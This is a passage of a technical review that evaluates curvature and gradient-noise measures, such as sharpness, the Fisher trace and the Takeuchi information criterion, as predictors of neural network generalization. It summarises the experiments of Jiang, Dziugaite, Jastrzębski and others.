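For every pair of models, they record V_μ, the sign of the difference in the measure, and V_g, the sign of the difference in the gap. The mutual information between the two signs is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They compute it among models that share the values of a set S of hyperparameters, and divide it by the entropy of V_g, which is the total uncertainty there was to reduce. The final score is the lowest value over all sets of at most two hyperparameters:

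K = min over S of I(V_μ; V_g | S) / H(V_g | S)

K lies between 0 and 1. A measure that reflects only depth gives no information once depth is fixed, so its K is 0. The VC dimension, a classical measure of model capacity that here depends only on depth and width, also scores 0.

Mutual information ignores direction, so a measure that is always wrong scores as high as one that is always right. If the four example networks are grouped by depth, the measure is wrong about both remaining pairs and scores 1. With no hyperparameter fixed, it scores 0.08, so K is 0.08. In the real study, a bound based on the largest singular value of each layer tended to rank the models backwards, with a τ of −0.537, but had a higher K than most other measures.

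A high K does not prove causation either. The study varied seven hyperparameters, so with two fixed, the other five could still affect both the measure and the gap. Fixing all seven would not solve this, because there would be no differences left to explain.

### Gradient noise and sharpness in 2,187 networks

Jiang and colleagues chose three values each for batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimizer, and trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with every combination, for a total of 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. They stopped training when the cross-entropy reached 0.01 and discarded the under 5% of networks that never reached that threshold. They left out data augmentation because it would have kept many networks from reaching it. They compared more than 40 measures with the generalization gap, then repeated the experiment five times on CIFAR-10 and once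 on SVHN, for more than 10,000 networks in total.

Their gradient-noise measure is the variance of the gradient over training examples and, unlike alpha, is not relative to the mean gradient. Their worst-case sharpness depends on how large an adversarial change to the weights can be before training error reaches about 10%. In the relative version, the permitted change to each weight is proportional to that weight's size. For comparison, they scored the true gap with random noise added.

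| Measure on CIFAR-10 | τ | Ψ | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient variance after one epoch | 0.070 | 0.098 | 0.001 |
| Gradient variance at the end | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.033 |
| Worst-case sharpness | 0.399 | 0.406 | 0.026 |
| Relative worst-case sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.054 |
| Steps to reach a loss of 0.1 | −0.264 | −0.279 | 0.013 |
| True gap with noise of 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.164 |
| True gap with noise of 5 points | 0.438 | 0.256 | 0.050 |

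The early gradient variance, which an early forecast would need, was barely better than chance. It ranked networks of different depths backwards, with a ψ of −0.517. The final variance had a positive ψ for all seven hyperparameters, but not on SVHN, where its ψ for dropout was negative, its τ was 0.059 and its Ψ was 0.131. Relative sharpness did about as well on SVHN as on CIFAR-10, with a Ψ of 0.517.

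Comparing a predictor with noisy versions of the true gap shows how small a validation set would predict the gap about as well. At an accuracy of 85%, a validation set of about 50 images has a standard error of 5 points. The final gradient variance did slightly better on Ψ than the true gap with that much noise, but worse on τ and K. Relative sharpness did about as well on Ψ as a validation set of about 320 images, which has a standard error of 2 points, but much worse on τ and K. A real validation set would do better than this comparison implies, because testing every network on the same images cancels some of the noise.

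### Worst cases instead of averages

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object to averaging because it can hide complete failures. They define an environment as two settings that differ only in one hyperparameter, such as a depth of 3 and a depth of 4. They train ten networks with different random seeds at each setting and compare all 100 pairs across the two settings. The sign-error is the share of pairs that the measure orders incorrectly, with more weight on pairs whose generalization gaps differ more. The robust sign-error is the highest sign-error in any environment. A measure that is always right in nine environments and always wrong in a tenth has an average sign-error of 0.1 and a robust sign-error of 1.

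They tested 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with about 1.6 million comparisons. Every measure had at least one environment in which it was wrong for every pair. Most measures predicted the effect of training-set size well but were wrong much more often about the effect of depth. One flatness measure based on random perturbations did well when depth went from 3 to 4 and failed completely when it went from 4 to 5. Almost all its failures were on CIFAR-10.

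Random variation between seeds was also a substantial problem. Dziugaite and colleagues excluded environments where the difference in generalization gap was too small to distinguish from noise, which left only 328 of the 4,000 that varied width. If a study keeps such environments, its scores for the measures partly reflect random noise.

The worst case is a harsh standard for a practical tool, since one bad environment among thousands is enough to fail it. But it also shows where the measure fails. Someone who only wants to compare learning rates needs a measure that is reliable across learning-rate environments, and can ignore its mistakes about depth.

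### Confounds

The learning rate is the most important confound because it affects both curvature and accuracy. As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues used the rule that a higher learning rate, within the range they tried, predicts a smaller generalization gap. Among networks that differed only in learning rate, this rule had a τ of 0.733, compared with 0.427 for final gradient variance and 0.762 for relative sharpness. Only sharpness predicted the gap better than the learning rate did, and the improvement was small. Any correlation between the early Fisher trace and final accuracy in runs with different learning rates may likewise be due to the learning rate.

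Comparing runs after the same number of epochs creates another confound. Some runs will have fitted the training data more closely by then, and many gradient measures, including the Fisher trace, change as the training loss falls. Jiang and colleagues found that training loss could be a strong predictor when they stopped training after a fixed number of steps. Even when they stopped runs at a training loss of 0.01, the small remaining differences in loss had a τ of 0.149 with the generalization gap, twice that of the early gradient variance.

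Stopping at equal loss does not remove differences in training speed. In the same study, networks that took more steps to reach a loss of 0.1 tended to have smaller generalization gaps. The number of steps, with its sign reversed, has a Ψ of 0.279, almost the same as that of the final gradient variance.

Within a single run, any two quantities that rise over time will correlate. If the generalization gap is 1, 3, 6 and 8 points at four successive checkpoints, the epoch number predicts it with a τ of 1. Following the gap in one run is therefore very weak evidence for a measure. The evidence is stronger if changes in the measure match changes in the gap from one checkpoint to the next, or if the measure distinguishes runs at the same epoch.

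Some predictors also use the held-out data on which they are supposed to predict performance. Gradients of held-out examples require held-out labels, and so do some published estimates of the Takeuchi criterion. Such a measure may be scientifically interesting, but a fair test compares it with the validation loss on the same examples. This problem is subtler when researchers choose the layer, threshold or checkpoint that gives the best correlation with test accuracy. They have then fitted the measure to the test data and need new runs to test it.

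Pooling different architectures can create a correlation or hide one. Jiang and colleagues tested the Fisher–Rao norm, which multiplies wᵀCw, where w is the network's weights, by a factor that grows with depth. The norm had a positive ψ for six of the seven hyperparameters, but its ψ for depth was −0.553 and its overall τ was only 0.078. The depth factor may partly explain these low values, because deeper networks in this study had smaller generalization gaps.

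### Rescaling the weights

Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised a well-known objection to flatness in 2017, based on how curvature depends on the way the parameters are written. Multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10, so one can multiply the weights entering a hidden unit by 10 and divide the weights leaving it by 10 without changing any prediction.

The two-weight network from the comparison of F and H, with logit z = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), shows the effect. At x = 1, with both weights at 1.48 and p = 0.9, its Fisher trace is

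tr(F) = p(1 − p)(w₁² + w₂²) = 0.09 × 4.39 = 0.396

Changing the weights to 14.8 and 0.148 doesn't change their product, so every prediction stays the same. However, w₁² + w₂² rises to about 220, and the trace rises by a factor of 50, to 19.8. The trace of H rises by the same factor because the two traces are equal in this network. More extreme rescalings can make the trace arbitrarily large, but in this example rescaling cannot reduce it below 0.396.

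Coherence measures have a related weakness. Rescaling a layer changes how much each layer contributes to the alpha of the whole network. It doesn't change the rescaled layer's own alpha or the GSNR of any weight, because it multiplies all the layer's per-example gradients by the same number. In the earlier example, a layer with an m-coherence of 1 and a tenth of the network's mean squared gradient length brought the overall value down from 40 to 36.1. If there is only one other layer, making this layer's weights ten times smaller and the other's ten times larger lowers the overall value to about 1.04 without changing the function.

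The objection proves that the trace cannot determine generalization by itself. The trace may still be useful for comparing networks that ordinary training produces, because training may rarely lead to such lopsided weights.

### A Fisher-based reply

*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) proposes tr(F⁻¹H) as a measure of sharpness that stays the same when the parameters are rescaled. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the new parameters with respect to the old ones, F becomes J⁻ᵀFJ⁻¹. At a minimum, where the gradient is zero, H changes in the same way, so F⁻¹H becomes J(F⁻¹H)J⁻¹, which has the same trace.

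The proof requires F to be invertible, but in a ReLU network it is not. In the two-weight example, raising w₁ by a tiny percentage and lowering w₂ by the same percentage does not change the predictions, so F is zero in that direction. The rescaling that motivates the new measure therefore makes the measure undefined.

In their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues avoid the inverse by summing H_ii/(F_ii + λ) over the parameters, where λ is a small constant. But in a ReLU classifier the diagonal entries of H and F are equal, so without λ each non-zero entry would contribute 1 and the sum would just count those parameters. On MNIST, the reported values were about 500 times the ordinary Hessian trace at all three batch sizes, so the new measure ranked the batch sizes in the same order as the trace.

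Ahmed and colleagues also trained networks at four learning rates, with one seed each. The τ between their sharpness and test error works out at 0.67 on MNIST and −0.33 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, sharpness fell as the learning rate rose, while accuracy peaked at 0.01 and dropped sharply at 0.1. They attribute that drop to a run that had not converged properly, which is a risk when comparing runs at equal epochs. They also present a bound on the generalization gap as evidence that flatter minima generalize better, but their sharpness is in the denominator, so the bound gets smaller as sharpness increases.

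### Larger re-tests of sharpness

Another way to remove the effect of rescaling is to perturb each weight in proportion to its size, as in the relative sharpness that did best in Jiang and colleagues' study. For small random perturbations, this adaptive sharpness is proportional to Σ w_i² H_ii. In the two-weight network, the sum is 0.87 both before and after the rescaling. In a ReLU classifier, F_ii can replace H_ii, so Σ w_i² F_ii is an alternative to the Fisher trace that is unaffected by rescaling and needs no inverse.

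Adaptive sharpness still depends on the model's confidence. Doubling w₂ raises p from 0.9 to 0.988 and lowers the sum to 0.47 without changing the predicted label. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) therefore tested adaptive sharpness with and without normalizing the logits. They compared only models with the same architecture and training set, which should have made the task easier.

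They found little support for sharpness as a predictor:

| Models | Result |
|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2% | Correlation with test error near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, a pretrained image model, almost all fine-tuned on ImageNet | No useful prediction of ImageNet error; flatter models did worse on shifted data |
| 50 copies of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned with different seeds | Correlation never above 0.04, even on a test where errors ranged from 45% to 95% |

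Some of these models had not reached near-zero training error, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same data augmentation, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the ResNets, τ was 0.30 with normalized logits and −0.36 without normalization. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation, even among models with the same augmentation.

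Sharpness fell as the learning rate rose. A high learning rate often helps when training a ResNet from scratch, but it can damage the useful features of a pretrained model, which would explain why flatter CLIP models did worse on shifted data. The link between sharpness and learning rate may also explain why sharpness seemed to predict generalization in earlier studies. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that learning rate, batch size and weight decay all affect the noise in SGD, so a study that varies all three may measure one trend several times. They also cite Simran Kaur and colleagues, who found that the largest Hessian eigenvalue does not always predict generalization either.

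The best definition of sharpness may depend on the data. In a simple linear model where each coefficient is the product of two weights, one version of average-case sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and the worst-case version equals the largest of them. The sum predicts generalization well if only a few inputs matter, and the maximum is better if many matter about equally. Even when Andriushchenko and colleagues knew which version suited the data, τ was about 0.8.

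### A test protocol

1. Choose the prediction task and fix the measure before looking at any test results. This includes the examples, the source of the labels, the layers and the checkpoint.
2. Train networks on a grid of settings with several seeds each. Vary the learning rate and at least one hyperparameter that has little to do with SGD noise, such as data augmentation, and analyse each architecture separately.
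3. Compare the networks at equal training loss. For an early forecast, record the number of steps each one took to get there.
4. Leave out pairs whose results differ by less than the variation between seeds.
5. Report ψ for each hyperparameter and the worst environment, as well as τ. If the measure is meant to give the size of the gap, report R² too.
6. Compare the measure with the validation loss at the same checkpoint, using a few hundred held-out examples.
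7. Compare it with training speed. Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, use the sum of the training losses over all epochs, which training already provides.
8. Compare it with the learning rate itself, and check whether the measure still ranks networks that share a learning rate.
9. Rescale two adjacent layers without changing the function, and compute the measure again.
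10. Repeat the test on a second dataset without adjusting anything.

Kuhn and colleagues add that optimizing a good measure during training should improve generalization. A positive result is useful, but Jiang and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from a negative one. A penalty on the measure may make training harder, or SGD may already keep the measure low without it.

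## Predicting final accuracy from the early Fisher trace

If the Fisher trace after a few epochs predicted final accuracy, researchers could drop bad settings without finishing the runs. Jastrzębski and colleagues (2021) reported that runs with a lower early trace ended with higher test accuracy on three image datasets. They also raised accuracy by penalizing the trace during training, which is stronger evidence than the correlation. But an earlier experiment that varied weight decay found the opposite correlation.

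### Critical learning periods

Interest in early Fisher information began with an experiment modelled on childhood cataracts. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained a network on blurred CIFAR-10 images, then on sharp ones for another 160 epochs. If the blur lasted longer than the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp images. Forty epochs of blur did the most harm at around epoch 30 and little harm later. Turning the images upside down or permuting the labels did no lasting damage.

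In a run without blur, the Fisher trace rose sharply and then fell as test accuracy levelled off. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell in much the same way, while the norm and covariance of the true-label gradients showed no clear trend. This similarity is weak evidence that the trace predicts final accuracy, because it rests on a single rise and fall and one curve was fitted to the other. The networks trained with blur are more informative, because their trace grew higher and stayed high after the blur ended, and their accuracy was lower.

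Achille and colleagues also found critical periods with a constant learning rate and with the Adam optimizer. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds them in networks without nonlinear activations and attributes them mainly to depth and the structure of the data. The rise in the trace could therefore be a symptom of early learning rather than the reason early learning matters.

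### When a higher trace is better

In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) turned weight decay and data augmentation on or off partway through 200-epoch runs. Stopping either one after about 100 epochs made no measurable difference to test accuracy. Starting weight decay 50 epochs late raised the test error of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 5% to 7%. Applying weight decay for only 50 epochs added 1.92 points of accuracy if it began at epoch 0, 1.39 if it began at epoch 25, and 0.24 if it began at epoch 50.

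Across these ResNets, the peak Fisher trace had a correlation of 0.92 with final test accuracy. The correlation for the final trace was only 0.29 and not statistically significant. This supports measuring the trace early, but the correlation is positive, so networks with higher peaks were more accurate.

Batch normalization may explain the sign of the correlation. Because it rescales a layer's outputs, halving the weights that feed into it leaves the predictions unchanged but doubles the gradients of those weights, which quadruples their contribution to the trace. Weight decay shrinks the weights, so it can raise the trace without changing what the network computes. It also raises the effective learning rate, which Golatkar and colleagues define as the learning rate divided by the squared norm of the weights. The average effective learning rate over the first 100 epochs correlated with accuracy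 at 0.96, slightly more strongly than the peak trace did.

When Jastrzębski and colleagues compared the early trace with accuracy, their ResNets had no batch normalization, and they used the same weight decay in every run on a given dataset. Someone who applied their rule to runs with different weight decay could easily choose the worst run.

In *Approximate Fisher Information Matrix to Characterise the Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Liao, Drummond and colleagues (2018) found that their most accurate ResNets clustered near the centre of the range on two statistics. The first was the average ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero singular value of a batch's gradients. The second was a weighted sum of the overall size of their matrix, which is C and not F because they used gradients with the true labels. They accumulated both statistics over training because readings from single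 batches were too noisy. They trained the ResNets on CIFAR-10 with batch sizes from 8 to 512 and learning rates from 0.025 to 0.4.

The networks' relative positions were already stable in the first ten epochs, so Liao and colleagues propose using them to judge new settings early. But a user must first find the good region by training enough networks to completion, and that region may differ for another dataset. Liao and colleagues located it using test errors, not a separate validation set.

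### Why small steps lead to high curvature

Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, explain how the learning rate could control early curvature. They assume that the curvature in the steepest direction grows until any further growth would make training unstable, and they call this the break-even point. For full-batch gradient descent it is the familiar limit of 2/η. With mini-batches, the curvature also varies from example to example, and training is stable only if

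(1 − ηλ)² + η²s²(m − B)/(B(m − 1)) ≤ 1

Here λ is the average curvature in the steepest direction, s is its standard deviation over examples, m is the number of training examples and B is the batch size. If s is ten times λ, m is very large and the learning rate is 0.1, the highest stable λ is 20 for the full batch, 10 for batches of 100, and 1.8 for batches of 10. With a small learning rate or large batches, curvature can therefore grow much higher before instability stops it.

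In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the largest Hessian eigenvalue peaked at 26.27 with a learning rate of 0.1 and at 211.17 with a rate of 0.01. Both peaks were close to the full-batch limits of 20 and 200, and both came early, at around 60% training accuracy. A higher learning rate also lowered the peak gradient noise in several other networks, including a DenseNet on ImageNet and a BERT transformer fine-tuned on a language task. The study left the connection with generalization to future work.

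The stability argument limits only the largest eigenvalue of H. The Fisher trace adds up sensitivity in every direction, so it could keep growing after the largest eigenvalue has stopped. Jastrzębski and colleagues (2021) measured the trace at every step of two runs of the same small network, so they could not have missed a brief spike. The trace in the run with the higher learning rate never reached the other run's peak.

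### The early trace and final accuracy

For the main comparison, they trained ResNets at three learning rates on each dataset. They recorded the trace when the training loss reached a threshold, which they set at roughly the point where the trace peaks.

| Dataset | Network | Learning rates | Loss threshold | Loss of a uniform guess | Seeds per setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 2 |
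| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-26 | 0.007, 0.01, 0.05 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 32 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-26 | 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 32 |

The runs crossed the threshold after 2 to 7 epochs, out of about 50 on ImageNet and 200 on the other two datasets. On all three datasets, the early trace correlated well with test accuracy. The same was true on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when the runs differed in batch size instead, from 100 to 700. Most runs reached about 99% training accuracy or more, so the result also holds for the generalization gap.

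The evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of runs, because each plot contains only three points, one for each learning rate or batch size. Three points fall into a perfect order by chance one time in six. The learning rate may also be a confound.

In a related experiment, Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the trace of H in two groups of networks trained on CIFAR-100. One group used learning rates of 0.0008, 0.001 and 0.0012, and the other used rates ten times higher. The second group had flatter trajectories and was always more accurate, but within each group the link between flatness and accuracy was weak. A similar experiment with two groups of batch sizes on CIFAR-10 gave the same result. The trace may therefore help detect a learning rate that is ten times too small, but it is unlikely to help choose between two reasonable ones.

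### Penalizing the trace

To test whether the trace itself matters, Jastrzębski and colleagues added a Fisher penalty to the loss:

(1/B) Σ ℓ(x_i, y_i) + α |(1/B) Σ g(x_i, ŷ_i)|², with ŷ_i drawn from p(y|x_i; θ)

The first term is the ordinary batch loss, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The second term, the squared length of the batch-averaged gradient, is used in place of the trace. On a small network, penalizing the squared gradient of one example instead gave almost the same accuracy, 79.7% compared with 80.0% for the batch-averaged version.

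Training on this loss requires second derivatives, because the gradient of a squared gradient must be computed. *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes two ways to do this, either backpropagating through the gradient calculation, as Jastrzębski and colleagues did, or comparing gradients at two nearby points. Jastrzębski and colleagues recomputed the penalty's gradient only every tenth step, and each epoch took between 9% and 69% longer.

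The first experiments used learning rates 10 to 30 times smaller than the best one found. Without a penalty, the small rate gave a test accuracy of 52.57% on TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), 36.86% for VGG-11 on CIFAR-100, and 71.32% for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The table gives test accuracy at the tuned rate without a penalty, then at the small rate with each of four penalties. Three of the penalties apply to the gradient computed with the true labels, the gradient computed with uniformly random labels, and the gradient with respect to the input image.

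| Network and data | Tuned rate | Fisher | True labels | Uniform labels | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, TinyImageNet | 54.67% | 56.73% | 56.44% | 55.41% | 52.79% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 66.09% | 66.41% | 64.42% | 66.39% | 62.12% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 45.86% | 49.87% | 47.35% | 48.26% | 45.26% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 53.96% | 57.05% | 57.68% | 58.15% | 58.68% |
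| Small CNN, CIFAR-10 | 76.94% | 79.66% | 75.73% | 79.76% | 75.68% |

In all five cases the Fisher penalty more than made up for the bad learning rate. It also made up for a bad batch size. With batches ten times larger than usual and half the learning rate, the small CNN reached 73.59% accuracy without the penalty and 78.7% with it.

Even with a tuned learning rate and data augmentation, the penalty raised accuracy from 54.70% to 60.00% on TinyImageNet and from 59.82% to 65.08% for VGG-11. The Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 gained about two points, and the small CNN gained 0.4. The DenseNet went from 74.41% to 74.19%, well within the variation between seeds. The TinyImageNet experiments had no validation set, so the choice of penalty strength may have relied on the test images. However, choosing the best of five strengths is unlikely to account for a gain of 5.3 points.

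Part of the effect comes from fitting the training data less closely. On TinyImageNet at the small learning rate, the penalty cut training accuracy from 99.96% to 81.05%. The generalization gap shrank by 23 points, but test accuracy rose by only 4, so judging the penalty by the gap greatly exaggerates its benefit.

These experiments show that penalizing the trace can improve accuracy, but not that the trace can rank networks by accuracy. Jastrzębski and colleagues also report the peak trace for the four CIFAR networks in the table. For each network, the run with a small learning rate and no penalty had the highest peak. Among the other five runs of each network, the run with the lower peak was more accurate in 21 of 40 pairs, about what guessing would achieve. For VGG-11, the peak was 50.88 with the tuned learning rate and 64.93 with the Fisher penalty, but the penalized network was four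 points more accurate. In these experiments, a very high trace was associated with lower accuracy, but below that level the trace was little help in predicting which run would be most accurate.

### The timing of the penalty

If early training matters most, a penalty applied late should help less. Jastrzębski and colleagues switched the Fisher penalty on after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 epochs. Late starts gave significantly worse final accuracy, though a short delay seemed to help slightly. They kept the penalty strength that had worked best in the earlier experiments, which puts late starts at a disadvantage because a shorter period of regularization might need a stronger penalty. The result still agrees with the weight-decay experiments of Golatkar and colleagues, in which late regularization had little effect.

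Early differences can also persist after their cause is removed. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained two ResNets for 20 epochs, one with settings that kept the trace low and one without. They then trained eight copies of each to the end under the same weak regularization. The copies of the low-trace network tended to reach flatter minima. However, the eight copies in each group share a starting point, so this is closer to comparing two networks than sixteen.

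### Noisy labels

Jastrzębski and colleagues suggest that the penalty works partly by slowing memorization. Suppose an example has a random label and the model's prediction for it is still uniform. A label drawn from the model then has the same distribution as the actual label, so the example's contribution to the Fisher trace equals its expected squared gradient length. The penalty shortens this gradient, so each step lowers the example's loss less and the model learns the random label more slowly. The penalty also applies to correctly labelled examples, but networks usually learn those earlier, and they should contribute less to the trace once learned.

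To test this, they replaced 25% or 50% of the CIFAR-100 training labels with random ones. They compared the penalties with mixup, a method that trains on blends of two images and their labels. The table shows test accuracy at the epoch with the best validation accuracy.

| Network and share of random labels | No penalty | Fisher | Uniform labels | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 25% | 41.74% | 60.18% | 58.46% | 52.31% |
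| VGG-11, 50% | 30.05% | 51.33% | 50.33% | 39.15% |
| ResNet, 25% | 53.30% | 58.31% | 57.60% | 61.61% |
| ResNet, 50% | 43.35% | 47.99% | 50.08% | 51.71% |

The gains for VGG-11 are large, and the penalty slowed learning on the mislabelled examples more than on the others. But with 25% random labels, the penalty also lowered VGG-11's final training accuracy on the correctly labelled examples from 99.79% to 79.52%.

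### The gradient-norm account

*Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) offers a different explanation for the benefit of large learning rates. It compares gradient descent with gradient flow, the path the parameters would follow with infinitely small steps.

1. Gradient flow moves θ at velocity −g, and g itself changes along the way. After time η, the flow has reached θ − ηg + ½η²Hg, to second order in η.
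2. One step of gradient descent ends at θ − ηg, so it differs from the flow by −½η²Hg.
3. The gradient of |g|² is 2Hg. Adding (η/4)|g|² to the loss therefore changes the flow by exactly the missing −½η²Hg.

Gradient descent behaves approximately like gradient flow on the loss plus (η/4)|g|², so it penalizes large gradients, and more strongly when the learning rate η is higher. In fully connected networks on MNIST, Barrett and Dherin found that higher learning rates came with smaller gradients and better test accuracy. Adding an explicit gradient penalty to the loss raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by more than 12%.

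The approximation becomes inaccurate near instability. For a parabola with curvature a and ηa = 0.1, a gradient step multiplies θ by 0.9, and the flow on the modified loss multiplies it by 0.9003. At ηa = 2, the step multiplies θ by −1, while the flow multiplies it by 0.018. Gradient flow on a parabola never oscillates, so this account cannot describe the unstable early phase that Jastrzębski and colleagues consider essential.

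Some later evidence suggests that instability plays a role. In small networks on Fashion-MNIST and a 5,000-image subset of CIFAR-10, *Can Stability be Detrimental?* (2024) finds that validation accuracy improves once the learning rate passes the stability limit, and falls again when the rate is far too high. The direct comparison of penalties is less decisive. The Fisher penalty beat the true-label penalty by 0.3 to 3.9 points in four of the five experiments with a small learning rate, and lost by 0.6 in the fifth.

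The two accounts are also similar. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) extends the analysis to SGD, which implicitly penalizes the squared length of mini-batch gradients. The expected squared length is about |g|² + tr(S)/B, so SGD penalizes gradient noise as well. With one example per batch, this sum is the trace of C, which differs from the Fisher trace only in using the true labels.

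*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) studies SGD on squared loss with fresh random noise added to the labels at every step. It proves that, near zero training error, SGD acts as if it penalized the summed squared length of the model's output gradients, which is proportional to the Fisher trace under squared loss. The theorem describes the end of training, so it does not cover the first few epochs of a classifier.

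Novack (2022), in *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*, observed that evidence on how much these competing hypotheses explain was lacking. Some later work does not try to provide it. For example, *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses the gradient-norm penalty as a known case to test its estimator, and says that it does not aim to revalidate the claims about generalization.

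### Does it have to be the Fisher trace?

Penalizing gradients under uniformly random labels worked nearly as well as the Fisher penalty. Test accuracy averaged 61.6% over the five experiments with a small learning rate, compared with 61.9% for the Fisher penalty and 60.3% for the true-label penalty.

Jastrzębski and colleagues point out that the uniform and Fisher penalties are the same when the model's predictions are close to uniform, as they may be early in training. The penalties diverge later. In the one-parameter logistic model with x = 1, the mean squared gradient at p = 0.5 is 0.25 whether labels are sampled from the model's predictions or uniformly. At p = 0.99, it is 0.0099 with the model's labels and 0.49 with uniform labels, about 50 times larger.

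The similar accuracies therefore fit the idea that the penalty has most of its effect early in training. They also fit a simpler explanation, that any penalty that makes the logits less sensitive to the parameters will help. Neither explanation gives much reason to think that the Fisher trace has a special role.

### Transformers and Adam

Jastrzębski and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only vision tasks, and they used SGD throughout. Few replications exist, and there seems to be no published test, even since 2025, of whether the early Fisher trace predicts final accuracy in transformers or in networks trained with Adam.

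The most closely related recent work uses Fisher information for other purposes. *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks the Fisher trace of an agent's policy and interprets a lower, stable trace as a possible sign of a flatter minimum, but it does not test the trace as a predictor. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026) includes small transformers, but it studies the eigenvectors of F, not its early trace.

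The SGD results may not carry over to Adam, because Adam divides each parameter's update by √v, where v is a running average of that parameter's squared gradients. Ignoring momentum, a step on a parabola is then stable only if the curvature is below 2√v/η, where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.001, the limit is 20 if √v is 0.01, but only 0.2 if √v is 0.0001. The curvature at which training becomes unstable depends on the size of the gradients as well as the learning rate, so a trace that indicates a badly chosen learning rate under SGD may not indicate one under Adam.

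## Estimating the generalization gap from curvature and gradient noise

The Fisher trace can at best rank networks by generalization, because it has no term for the sampling noise in the training set. The Takeuchi information criterion (TIC), which Kei Takeuchi proposed in 1976, combines curvature with gradient noise to estimate the generalization gap in units of loss. Its derivation assumes a single minimum and far more examples than parameters. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions, so only experiments can show whether TIC works for them.

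### How sampling noise creates a gap

Let θ* be the parameters that minimize the loss over the full data distribution, and θ̂ the parameters that minimize the average loss on N training examples. The training set is a random sample, so θ̂ differs from θ* by a random amount. Let H be the Hessian at θ*, and C the gradient second-moment matrix at θ*.

1. At θ*, the per-example gradients average to zero over the full distribution. Over the N training examples they average to a random vector e, with covariance C/N.
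2. The training loss reaches its minimum where its own gradient is zero. The gradient changes at a rate given by H, so this minimum lies at about θ* − H⁻¹e.
3. Moving from θ* to θ̂ raises the loss on the full distribution by about ½eᵀH⁻¹e, which averages to tr(H⁻¹C)/(2N).
4. The same move lowers the training loss by the same amount, because θ̂ is the bottom of a bowl with nearly the same curvature.
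5. At θ* itself, the training and held-out losses are equal on average. The two changes therefore add up to the whole gap:

expected gap ≈ tr(H⁻¹C)/N

TIC is the training loss plus this penalty, although many authors also use the name for the penalty alone.

With one parameter, the penalty is the gradient variance divided by the curvature and by N. If the noise stays the same, more curvature means a smaller gap, because noise moves the parameter less in a steep minimum. This is the opposite of the usual argument for flat minima. In real networks noise and curvature often rise together, so curvature alone is a poor guide to their ratio.

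If the model's probabilities at θ* are the true ones, labels drawn from the model have the same distribution as the real labels, so C and H both equal F. H⁻¹C is then the identity matrix, and its trace is the number of parameters, d. The gap is therefore d/N, the penalty in the older Akaike information criterion (AIC). For the small Inception network from the random-label experiment, with 1.6 million parameters and 50,000 images, AIC would predict a gap of 32, although guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3.

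TIC can detect differences in the generalization gap that flatness measures and AIC miss. Suppose θ estimates the mean of 10-dimensional data from 1,000 examples, with loss ½|x − θ|². H is the identity matrix whatever the data, and C is the covariance of the data. With unit variance in every dimension, the estimated gap is 10/1,000 = 0.01. This matches a direct calculation, which gives an expected training loss of 4.995 and an expected held-out loss of 5.005. If the variance doubles, the gap doubles to 0.02, but the curvature stays the same, so no measure of flatness could detect the difference, and AIC would give 0.01 in both cases.

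### Tests on small networks

Thomas and colleagues tested TIC in the experiments they used to compare F, C and H. They first trained networks with one hidden layer on 2,000 SVHN images, three times for each setting. One series varied the width from 8 to 100 hidden units, and another kept it at 70 while raising the share of random labels from 0 to 100%. TIC matched the gap more closely than either AIC or a measure of how sensitive the loss is to changes in the input image. AIC could not track changes in the gap in the second series because the number of parameters stayed the same.

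Across the full collection of small networks, with training sets of 5,000 to 50,000 examples, TIC followed the generalization gap closely. The trace of H had a much weaker relationship with the gap.

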